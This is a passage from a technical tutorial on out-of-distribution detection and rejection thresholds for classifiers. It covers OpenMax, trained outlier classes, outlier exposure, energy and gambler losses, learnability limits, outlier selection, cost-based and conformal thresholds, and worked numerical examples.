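where rₖ is 1 for the highest-scoring class and smaller for those below it. As Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, describe it, the classifier rejects an input if the unknown output is the largest or if the largest output is below a threshold.

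Suppose two classes have mean score vectors of (10, 2) and (2, 10), with λ = 3 and κ = 4 for both, and r is 1 for the leading class and 0.5 for the other. An input with scores of 8 and 6 has a softmax output of 0.88 for the first class, but it is 4.5 from that class's mean vector, where F is 0.99. OpenMax therefore reduces the scores to 0.06 and 3 and gives the unknown output a score of 10.9, which raises its softmax output above 0.999. An input with scores of 9 and 2.5 is only 1.1 from the first mean vector, so OpenMax still gives that class a softmax output of 0.999.

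The factor 1 − F resembles a possibilistic membership whose scale comes from the most distant class members instead of the average ones. OpenMax measures distance between score vectors, so it accepts a fox as a dog if the network gives the fox the scores of a typical dog. The formula is also suited only to positive scores, because moving part of a negative score to the unknown output raises the class score and lowers the unknown output.

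Roady and colleagues trained one network on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes of Places, a collection of scene photographs. On ImageNet, OpenMax had a lower AUROC than the largest softmax output for all three kinds of outlier, for example 0.74 against 0.79 for ImageNet classes left out of training. On Places, OpenMax had the higher AUROC for all three, for example 0.63 against 0.59 for classes left out of training. The researchers had tuned OpenMax's settings on random noise, so those settings may not suit photographs.

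### What a trained outlier output estimates

If training outliers are available, the builder can label them all as class K + 1 and train with ordinary cross-entropy. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan et al., 2021) argues for this design and calls the extra class an abstention class.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs for an input match how often each label occurs there. Let f(x) be the density of known-class inputs at x, g(x) the density of training outliers, and π the share of outliers in the training data. The probability that a training example at x comes from a known class is

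a(x) = (1 − π) f(x) / [(1 − π) f(x) + π g(x)]

The ideal network therefore outputs 1 − a for the outlier class and a·P(k | x) for each known class k, where P(k | x) is the probability that a known-class input x belongs to class k. The outlier output depends on π, so a builder has to correct it for the real share of outliers, as the next section explains.

When the training outliers are spread uniformly, 1 − a is the noise probability of the Gaussian mixture with a uniform component. Training outliers with a different distribution give different boundaries. The table shows the ideal outlier output for the running example, with classes at 0 and 4, a standard deviation of 1, and as many training outliers as known-class examples.

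| Input | Training outliers near 20 | Training outliers spread from −30 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the training outliers all lie near 20, the ideal network accepts the input at −20, even though no input in the table is farther from its nearest class. The input is much farther from the training outliers than from the nearest class, so a known class is the more likely source. A noise cluster with δ = 3 would reject the input.

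Training an outlier output can improve how inputs are ranked, which changing the threshold δ cannot do. For example, the network can rank an outlier close to a known class as more likely to be an outlier than an unusual but genuine member of that class, provided that the training outliers included similar examples.

### Other losses for the same training outliers

Outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) adds no output for outliers. The network learns the known classes as usual, and for each training outlier the loss is lowest when all K outputs equal 1/K. The average target for class k at x is a·P(k | x) + (1 − a)/K, where a is the probability that a training input at x comes from a known class. An ideal network outputs this average. The classifier rejects an input if the largest output is low.

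Energy regularisation, by Weitang Liu and colleagues (2020), uses the information that softmax discards. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Scores of 9 and 1 have an energy of −9 and scores of −91 and −99 have an energy of 91, although their softmax outputs are the same. The loss adds a squared penalty when a known-class example has an energy above a limit m_in, or an outlier has one below a higher limit m_out. Minimising the average penalty at x gives

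E = a·m_in + (1 − a)·m_out

With limits of −25 and −7, an input equally likely to come from either source should have an energy of −16. Adding a constant to every score changes the energy but not the softmax outputs, so the ideal network can meet this condition and still classify as well as before.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) proposed the entropic open-set loss and the Objectosphere loss in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. The entropic open-set loss makes the network's outputs for outliers as uncertain as possible, as outlier exposure does (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*). The Objectosphere loss also controls the length r of the network's feature vector, by adding a penalty of r² for an outlier and (ξ − r)² for a known-class example whose length is below a chosen value ξ. Taken alone, these penalties are smallest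 on average when r = aξ, where a is the probability that the input belongs to a known class, so r/ξ is a further estimate of a.

Deep Gamblers, by Ziyin Liu and colleagues (2019), does have a (K + 1)th output but uses no training outliers. Its loss for an example of class y is

−log(p_y + p_{K+1}/o)

where o is a reward between 1 and K. The network divides its output like a gambler who can bet on each class or keep some money back. The money kept back earns less than a correct bet but is not lost on a wrong one. The ideal network keeps everything back when no class has a probability above 1/o.

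With o = 1.82, this happens when the largest class probability is below 0.55, which is Chow's rule with t = 0.45. With two classes, the abstention output falls to 0.67 when the larger probability is 0.7 and to 0.22 when it is 0.9, so this output measures ambiguity. In the running example, the class at 4 has a probability of almost 1 at 20, so the ideal abstention output there is close to 0. A builder who chooses this loss for its extra output still needs another way to reject outliers.

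### Where the methods are equivalent

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that most of these methods estimate the same two quantities. One is a. The other, which we can call c, is the largest of the class probabilities P(k | x). They compared the scores of ideal networks, written here so that a low score marks an outlier:

| Method | Score | Ideal value |
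|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | One minus the outlier output | a |
| Energy regularisation | Negative energy | a·(m_out − m_in) − m_out |
| Outlier class | Largest known-class output | a·c |
| Outlier exposure | Largest output | a·(c − 1/K) + 1/K |

The ideal energy score is an increasing function of a, so it ranks inputs in the same order as a and has the same AUROC and FPR95. The same is true of a binary detector that learns to separate known-class inputs from training outliers. If the deployed outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, no score can rank inputs better than a.

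Outlier exposure and the largest known-class output also use c, which can make detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts which country a one-euro coin comes from, using a photograph of one side. The national side differs by country, but the common side is the same everywhere. The training outliers are poker chips. With 20 countries, the ideal scores are as follows.

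| Photograph | a | c | a·c | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | any | 0 | 0.05 |

Outlier exposure gives the common side and the poker chip the same score, so no threshold can separate an ambiguous coin from an outlier. The product a·c can separate them, but only with a threshold below 0.05. A builder who wants to send ambiguous inputs and outliers to different places should therefore keep a and c as separate scores.

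Using c helps when the outliers seen in deployment differ from the training outliers and a is unreliable. An outlier may then get a high a but a low c, because the network spreads its probability across several classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a·c as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown.

The equivalence holds for ideal networks. Real networks are trained on limited data for a limited time, so two losses with the same ideal solution can produce different networks.

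### How the methods compare in tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured those differences by training networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with almost nine million OpenImages photographs as training outliers. They produced the energy network by fine-tuning an ordinary classifier for ten passes. None of the test outliers came from OpenImages. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Known classes | Test outliers | No training outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy | Outlier output | Largest known-class output |
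|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of seven sets | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 47.4 | 39.5 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of six sets | 67.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 33.3 |

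All the methods greatly reduce the mean, and the differences between them are small. The means are misleading because they include noise images and classrooms, and the networks trained with outliers reject almost all of these. When the known classes are CIFAR-100 and the outliers are the similar photographs of CIFAR-10, every method accepts more outliers than a network trained without outliers. The two scores that depend only on *a* do worst on these near outliers, and the outlier output does best on house numbers, which fits the argument about *c*.

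Adding the outlier class did not reduce accuracy on the known classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.2% both with and without the outlier class. On CIFAR-100, it was 77.6% with the class and 77.2% without it. The fine-tuned energy network was less accurate, at 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on CIFAR-100.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the yes-or-no detector. On CIFAR-10, its mean FPR95 was 23.5% as a separate network and 19.6% when it shared all but the last layer with the classifier. Multiplying its output by c reduced this to 16.0%, about the same as the outlier class. Unlike an outlier class, a yes-or-no output can also be trained on inputs from the known classes without class labels, which is useful when labels are expensive.

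In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) compared the (K + 1)-class loss with the energy loss, using the same selection of training outliers for both. The (K + 1)-class loss had an FPR95 of 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on CIFAR-100, and the energy loss had 2.5% and 15.1%. The standard deviation across repeated runs of the energy version was 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 difference could easily be chance and the CIFAR-100 difference is modest. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the outlier output did better than energy on CIFAR-100 with one set of training outliers and worse with another.

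These experiments date from 2022 and use 32-by-32-pixel images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests newer scores and networks. Its training methods include Deep Gamblers but no loss that uses training outliers, so its results do not replace the comparison above.

An outlier class should be compared with different detection scores on different types of network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the outliers became less similar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer design, the leading scores mainly measured how badly a simplified description reproduced the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could also predict a shortlist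 of good scores for a new network from the geometry of its training features, without any outliers. In a move from one convolutional design to another, choosing from the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. A builder should therefore try several current scores on the network in question before collecting training outliers.

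### Why one kind of outlier does not teach another

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with house numbers as the only training outliers, and again with Tiny Images, a very large and varied collection of small web photographs. The table gives the FPR95 of the outlier output in percent, except in the column without training outliers, which uses the largest softmax output.

| Test outliers | No training outliers | Trained on house numbers | Trained on Tiny Images |
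|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Classrooms | 52.7 | 53.0 | 1.3 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 62.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 55.2 | 24.8 |
| OpenImages | 66.4 | 64.4 | 25.2 |
| Faces | 83.8 | 67.9 | 0.2 |

The network trained on house numbers rejects new house numbers perfectly but accepts every image of uniform noise, probably because it needs only a few features to tell house numbers from animals and vehicles. Smooth noise may happen to share those features, unlike uniform noise. The yes-or-no detector does even worse, accepting 96% of the classroom images.

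Roady and colleagues found the same limit with larger images. They used Dhamija and colleagues' loss, which trains the network to give uniform outputs for outliers and penalizes feature length. The ImageNet network was trained with Places photographs as outliers, and the Places network with ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROC using the largest softmax output as the detection score.

| Known classes | Test outliers | No training outliers | With training outliers |
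|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | Places | 0.823 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet, 500 classes | Other ImageNet classes | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| Places, 217 classes | ImageNet | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| Places, 217 classes | Other Places classes | 0.589 | 0.600 |

Training with outliers raises AUROC sharply when the test outliers come from the same collection as the training outliers, but hardly at all when they are unfamiliar classes from the collection that supplied the known classes. A new disease or a new product is like the second case, because it resembles the known classes. The highest AUROC that any score in the study reached on the other Places classes was 0.714, with a network trained without outliers.

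### Limits on what can be learned

Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether more data could ever solve the problem. In their definition, an algorithm receives n examples of known classes and no outliers, and chooses a classifier from a fixed family H. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is its expected loss on test data that contain some share of outliers. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if one algorithm A satisfies

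E[R(A(S))] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where S is the training sample, the minimum is over the classifiers in H (strictly, an infimum), and ε(n) is a single sequence that falls to zero as n grows.

Their first impossibility theorem covers the set of all situations, including those in which known-class inputs and outliers overlap. Detection is not learnable over this set if H contains one classifier that accepts an input and another that rejects it. To see why, suppose that all known-class inputs and outliers are identical to that input. The best decision is to accept it if 10% of the test inputs are outliers and to reject it if 90% are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both.

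A second theorem covers situations in which known inputs and outliers never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold together:

- for every possible input, H contains a classifier that rejects it;
- the accept-or-reject boundaries in H have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex they can be;
- there is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that a classifier in H can accept.

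Decision boundaries of limited complexity cannot separate known inputs from outliers in every arrangement. When they cannot, the best compromise depends on the outliers, and the training data contain no information about them.

Detection may still be possible in a particular application despite the theorems. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that some of the conditions may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.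 However, non-uniform learnability doesn't give builders a sample size that is sure to be large enough.

Training outliers add information only about the regions where they lie. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, prove an upper bound on the error of a detector trained with outliers. Most terms in the bound shrink with good training and more data. The exception is the largest disagreement, on deployment data, between a detector that is ideal for the training outliers and one that is ideal for the outliers encountered in deployment.

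Such a disagreement arises in the running example, where the training outliers are near 20. A detector that rejects everything above 12 is almost perfect on the training data, and so is one that also rejects everything below −8. Only the second rejects the input at −20. A million more training outliers near 20 would not show which detector is right about that input, but a few at −20 would. Yao and colleagues prove that adding new kinds of outliers never raises their upper limit on the error, but the error itself may not fall even when the limit does.

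### Choosing the training outliers

The choice of training outliers can matter more than the choice of loss. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 ranged from 54% to 72% across different losses and scores. Changing the training outliers from OpenImages to Tiny Images reduced it from 72% to 25% for the outlier output, although the networks also differed in how the known images were augmented. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that CIFAR's images came from Tiny Images, so the better training outliers shared a source with the test outliers, which limits how far the result generalizes. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contains offensive pictures.

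Real outliers that a system encounters in use are the best training examples for its outlier class, such as skin conditions too rare to have their own class in a dermatology classifier, or requests that a telephone assistant cannot serve. If no such examples are available, developers can use a large, varied collection of the same type of data, such as general photographs for an image classifier.

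Most images in a large collection are so unlike the known classes that the network soon rejects them easily and learns little more from them. POEM, the method of Ming and colleagues, therefore mines the collection for outliers near the boundary. At the start of each pass through the training data, it

1. draws a random pool of 400,000 candidates;
2. scores each one with a simple linear detector on the network's features, whose weights it samples at random from those that fit the recent data;
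3. keeps the 50,000 candidates with scores closest to zero, where the detector is least sure;
4. trains the network on these and the known classes, then updates the detector.

Because the method samples the weights, one mistaken estimate does not make it choose the same region every time. With the energy loss, mining outliers instead of choosing them at random reduced the FPR95 from 4.6% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.3% to 15.1% on CIFAR-100. Using three times as many random outliers reduced the CIFAR-100 figure only to 19.2% and increased the training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours. POEM took 10.3 hours.

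A builder can also create artificial outliers. Costache and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues (2018) in which a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learn to produce realistic examples, creates inputs near the edge of the known classes. Roady and colleagues left such methods out of their study because the training was unstable on large data sets. Yao and colleagues instead create each new outlier as a weighted average of two training outlier images. They report relative reductions in FPR95 of 24% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100 compared with earlier advanced methods.

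Their theory assumes that a mixture of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind, but the mixture could still belong to a known class. In the running example, mixing outliers at −20 and 20 in equal parts gives an input at 0, the centre of a class. Blending two photographs rarely produces a convincing image of a third object, but mixing is risky when the inputs have only a few numerical features.

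Pure noise is the easiest outlier data to generate, but it is usually a weak choice. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal detector trained against uniform noise ranks inputs by the density of the known classes alone. They see little reason to expect that learning to separate photographs from noise would teach a network much about photographs of other things. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, provide indirect evidence. They plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise images. New noise images formed one cluster apart from every class, while CIFAR-100 images were scattered among the known classes, so rejecting the noise cluster would not reject them. The study did not test an outlier class, because its training noise carried the labels of known classes.

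Near outliers are the most informative, but they are also the most likely to be unrecognised members of a known class. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, one of them dogs, and 10% of the training outliers are also dogs. If the known and outlier sets have equal weight in training, a dog is equally likely to come from either, so the ideal outlier output for every dog is 0.5. If only 1% of the outliers are dogs, the ideal output is 0.09. Calculating rejection rates separately for each class would reveal this problem. Mining makes the overlap worse because it favours outliers that look like known inputs. Roady and colleagues removed 18 classes that ImageNet and Places share, and warn that with 1,000 or more known classes, it is extremely difficult to find outliers that belong to none of them.

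The training outliers and the known images should also go through the same processing. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the two are resized by different methods, the network can separate them perfectly by the traces of resizing and learn nothing useful about their content. Results from Ming and colleagues may show this effect. Their public CIFAR-100 model accepted none of the resized photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but 50% of the cropped ones.

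An attacker can make small, deliberate changes to an outlier so that the network assigns it to a known class. ATOM, by Chen and colleagues (2021), finds difficult outliers during training, alters them in this way, and trains the network to assign them to the outlier class. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared ATOM with the same method without alterations, testing both only on ordinary outliers. ATOM's FPR95 was 7.8% against 8.2% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% against 32.6% on CIFAR-100, so training on altered outliers had little effect on the detection of ordinary ones. As with other training outliers, the protection may not extend to outliers altered in ways that the training did not cover.

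## Setting the rejection threshold for a deployed system

Each method described so far gives an input a score for how outlying it is, and the system still needs a cut-off on that score. The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many outliers the system receives.

### A rule from costs

Suppose an expert reviews every rejected input at a cost of €2, and each outlier the classifier accepts does €42 of damage. Accepting an outlier then costs A = €40 more than rejecting it, and rejecting a known-class input costs R = €2 more than accepting it. Let π be the share of outliers among deployed inputs, and let f(x) and g(x) be the densities of known-class inputs and outliers at x.

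Outliers arrive at x in proportion to πg(x), and known-class inputs in proportion to (1 − π)f(x). Rejecting is therefore cheaper when πg(x)A exceeds (1 − π)f(x)R, which rearranges to

g(x)/f(x) > (R/A) · (1 − π)/π

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such an input is among outliers as among known-class inputs. The right side is the same for every input. With 1% outliers, the right side is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the system should reject an input only if it is about five times as common among outliers. With 10% outliers, the right side is 0.45, so the system should reject even some inputs that are twice as common among the known classes. In both cases, the system rejects an input when its probability of being an outlier exceeds R/(A + R), or 4.8%.

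If both classes in the running example have a standard deviation of 1 and the outliers are spread evenly from −30 to 30, the limit on the outer side of each class is 2.86 from the centre with 1% outliers and 1.84 with 10%.

A builder rarely knows f and g, but the rule also holds with the detector's score in place of x. The builder can therefore check the threshold by having an expert label a sample of inputs that the system only just rejected. If fewer than 1 in 21 are outliers, the threshold is too strict for these costs.

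### Adding mistakes between known classes

The rule above assumes that every accepted known-class input gets the right label. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, add the risk of a wrong one. If c(x) is the largest class probability and a wrong label costs M, accepting a known-class input at x costs M(1 − c(x)) on average. The system should then reject when

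M(1 − c(x)) + A · π/(1 − π) · g(x)/f(x) > R

Franc and colleagues prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost. The first term measures ambiguity, as in Chow's rule, and is the only term left when there are no outliers. The table applies the rule to the running example with M = 10 and 1% outliers.

| Input | Wrong-label term | Outlier term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Accept |
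| 1.64 | 1.92 | 0.10 | 2.02 | Reject |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 5.12 | Reject |
| 7 | 0.00 | 3.04 | 3.04 | Reject |

The input at 1.64 would pass a separate test for either reason, but the two risks together cost more than a review.

Franc and colleagues offer another way to set the balance when nobody can quantify the harm from mistakes or estimate π. The builder sets a minimum share of known-class inputs to accept and a maximum share of outliers to accept, then minimises the error rate on the accepted known-class inputs. The best rule is again a weighted sum of the same two quantities, with a weight and threshold that depend on the two limits. In their synthetic example with three overlapping classes, the system had to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of outliers. Rejecting inputs by ambiguity alone could not meet both limits. Using the likelihood ratio alone met them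 with an error rate of 15.7%, and using the weighted sum reduced this to 13.3%, although the ratio and the sum both had an AUROC of 0.88.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form from a limit on the total share of rejections. It also shows why a threshold on the largest softmax output cannot replace that rule. Suppose the training data included ten classes but not an eleventh. At one input, the missing class has a probability of 0.9 and each known class 0.01. At another, the missing class has a probability of 0 and each known class 0.1. A perfect classifier of the ten known classes outputs 0.1 for each of them at both inputs, so any softmax threshold either accepts both inputs or rejects both.

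Detectors only approximate the two terms, and the gains from adding them vary. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as outliers, Franc and colleagues combined the largest softmax output with a nearest-neighbour distance. When the system kept 80% of known-class images, its error rate on them was 0.652%, compared with 0.676% for softmax alone and 0.665% for the distance alone. But with handwritten digits as the known classes and pictures of clothing as outliers, the single score REACT reached an AUROC of 0.985, while their two combinations reached 0.976 and 0.962, which contradicts their claim that combined scores performed best on every measure.

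Narasimhan and colleagues found larger gains and losses from combining scores. On ImageNet, one of their combinations had the lowest combined cost on five of eight outlier sets. Another, which differed only in its outlier score, did worse than the plain softmax output on all eight. A builder should therefore choose the misclassification score and the outlier score separately before adding them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified inputs on both types of network they tested, while the best scores for detecting outliers varied.

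### A day of 100,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are outliers. Its threshold keeps 95% of known-class inputs, and its FPR95 is 30%. It rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 known-class inputs and 700 of the 1,000 outliers, and accepts the other 300 outliers. Only 12% of the 5,650 rejected inputs are outliers. The table repeats the calculation for other outlier shares.

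| Share of outliers | Known-class inputs rejected | Outliers rejected | Outliers accepted | Outliers among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 70 | 30 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 4,950 | 700 | 300 | 12% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 61% |

Every row uses the same detector and threshold. An expert who reviews the rejected inputs finds mostly outliers when outliers make up 10% of all inputs, but mostly ordinary inputs when they make up 1%. Outliers make up 3.4% of accepted inputs in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

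Using the costs above, and ignoring errors where the classifier confuses one known class with another, rejection at this threshold prevents €28,000 of damage a day when 1% of inputs are outliers, and costs €9,900 a day in reviews of known-class inputs. When 0.1% are outliers, it prevents €2,800 of damage and costs €9,990, so the company would lose less money by accepting every input. Rejection breaks even at about one outlier in 280 inputs. Keeping 95% of known-class inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and a system that receives few outliers usually needs a threshold that rejects fewer inputs.

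The builder therefore needs an estimate of π, the share of inputs that are outliers. The total rejection rate is not a reliable way to get one. It should be 5% with no outliers and rise by 0.65 points for each extra 1% of outliers, but it would also reach 5.65% without any outliers if a small change in the known-class inputs raised their own rejection rate to that level. Labelling a random sample avoids this confusion, but if 1% of inputs are outliers, 1,000 labels would turn up only about ten, give or take three.

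### Correcting a trained outlier output

A network with an outlier class learns the share of outliers in its training data, here called π_t. If half the examples in each training batch are outliers, π_t is 0.5, however large the two collections are. The ideal outlier output p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = π_t/(1 − π_t) · g(x)/f(x)

To use the output at a real share π, the builder multiplies these odds by

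w = [π/(1 − π)] / [π_t/(1 − π_t)]

and converts the result back to a probability. With π_t = 0.5 and π = 0.01, w is 1/99. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 0.09, so the corrected probability is only 0.08. An output of 0.99 becomes 0.5. Adding log w, here −4.6, to the outlier class's score before the softmax does the same thing and also corrects the outputs for the known classes.

With the costs above, the system should reject an input when the uncorrected output exceeds 0.83 if outliers make up 1% of deployed inputs, or 0.31 if they make up 10%. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would reject too many inputs in the first case and too few in the second. The correction relies on the network's outputs being accurate probabilities and on outliers in deployment resembling those in training.

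Unlabelled inputs from the deployed system can supply more realistic training outliers, but they come mixed with known-class inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues handle this by training a yes-or-no output to separate the mixture from labelled known-class examples. If q is the share of known-class inputs in the mixture, the ratio between the two densities is

ρ(x) = q + (1 − q) · g(x)/f(x)

For an input that cannot be an outlier, g(x) is zero and ρ(x) equals q, so the builder can estimate q by averaging ρ over such inputs. The likelihood ratio is then (ρ − q)/(1 − q). For example, if q = 0.9 and ρ = 1.9, the likelihood ratio is 10. Dividing by 1 − q magnifies errors in ρ, so in this example an error of 0.1 in ρ changes the ratio by 1.

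Narasimhan and colleagues compared eleven methods with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The method trained on a mixture had the lowest combined cost in five of seven tests when the mixture's outliers came from the same collection as the test outliers. When they came from a different collection, it had the lowest combined cost in only three of ten tests.

### Thresholds from known-class data alone

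Without any outliers, a builder can still control how many known-class inputs the system rejects. The quantile rule for δ does this approximately, by accepting a chosen share of held-out examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with an exact guarantee. For n held-out examples and a score that is higher for more outlying inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

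p(x) = (1 + number of held-out examples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Suppose n = 99 and two of the held-out examples score at least as high as the new input. Its p-value is 3/100 = 0.03, so a system that rejects at 0.05 or below rejects it. For a new input from a known class, the chance of a p-value of t or less is guaranteed to be at most t. Such an input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked by score. If no scores tie, the chance that it ranks in the top five, and is therefore rejected, is exactly 5%.

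The added ones in the formula matter for small samples. With 20 held-out examples, the plain quantile rule puts the threshold at the second-highest score, and a new known-class input has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it. The conformal rule rejects only inputs that score above all 20, which lowers that chance to 1/21 (4.8%). A p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 examples and a 1% limit at least 99.

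This guarantee holds on average over the held-out samples the builder might have drawn. The one sample in use may give a threshold that is too strict, and the system will then reject too many known-class inputs every day. Bates and colleagues show that the true rejection rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. The table lists values for a 5% limit.

| Held-out examples | Mean rejection rate | Standard deviation |
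|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points |
| 9,999 | 5% | 0.2 points |

With 19 examples, the chance that the system rejects more than 10% of known-class inputs is 13.5%, and with 99 it is 2.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that, with a chosen confidence, are valid for the particular sample in use. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the system rejects less often under this stronger guarantee.

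If inputs arrive in batches, the builder can instead limit the share of known-class inputs among the rejections, which was 88% in the example with 1% outliers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of known-class inputs among the rejections is then at most α, on average over held-out samples. The procedure needs many held-out examples. To reject ten inputs from a batch of 1,000 with α = 0.2, all ten must have p-values of 0.002 or less, which requires at least 499 held-out examples.

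### Missed outliers and changed conditions

Like the quantile rule, the conformal formula uses no information about outliers, so its guarantee holds even for a poor score. If the threshold were set to reject 5% of known-class inputs, a random score would lead the system to accept 95% of outliers. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites a benchmark of image detectors in which thresholds that accepted 95% of known-class inputs also accepted 60% to 96% of outliers.

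A p-value of 0.03 also does not mean the input has a 3% chance of belonging to a known class. On the day when 1% of inputs are outliers, 88% of the inputs rejected at the 5% threshold belong to known classes.

The guarantee for known-class inputs depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the held-out and new inputs carries no information. A new camera breaks this condition and also makes the quantile rule unreliable. If the scores of known-class inputs follow a normal distribution, the threshold that rejects 5% of them lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. A change that raises every score by one standard deviation would make the system reject 26% of them, and no number of held-out examples from the old camera would reveal the change. *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions for changed conditions. These give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs, so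 they work only if such examples exist.

### A threshold for each class

Suppose that two equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with centres far apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that the score is the distance to the nearest centre. A shared threshold of 3.3 rejects 5% of known-class inputs overall, but 0.1% of the narrow class and 9.9% of the wide one. Separate thresholds of 1.96 and 3.92 reject 5% of each class. They also reduce the accepted length of the line by 11%, so the system accepts 11% fewer outliers if these are spread evenly along it.

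The conformal version computes one p-value for each class, using only that class's held-out examples, and rejects an input if all of its p-values are 0.05 or less. The system can reject a member of a class only if the p-value for its own class is that low, so it rejects at most 5% of each class on average. But the rate for a particular class can be well above 5% if the class has few held-out examples. With 100 classes and 19 held-out examples of each, the Beta distribution implies that 13 or 14 of the class thresholds, each applied alone, would reject more than 10% of their class.

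Rejecting the same share of each class is a choice about fairness, and it can conflict with the rule that minimizes expected loss. In the example with a narrow class, a wide class and evenly spread outliers, that rule achieves a 5% overall rejection rate by rejecting about 3% of the narrow class and 7% of the wide one, whose members are spread more thinly. The accepted region is only about 1% smaller than with equal rates, so equal rates let in few extra outliers here.

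Differences in the cost of errors can also justify a separate threshold for each label. If a skin classifier labels an unfamiliar tumour "harmless", the patient may go home untreated, but if it labels the tumour "biopsy", the biopsy will probably expose the mistake. Suppose the first error costs €402, the second costs €42, and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. The system should then accept a "harmless" label only if the likelihood ratio is below 0.495, but accept a "biopsy" label up to 4.95.

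### How well thresholds transfer to new data

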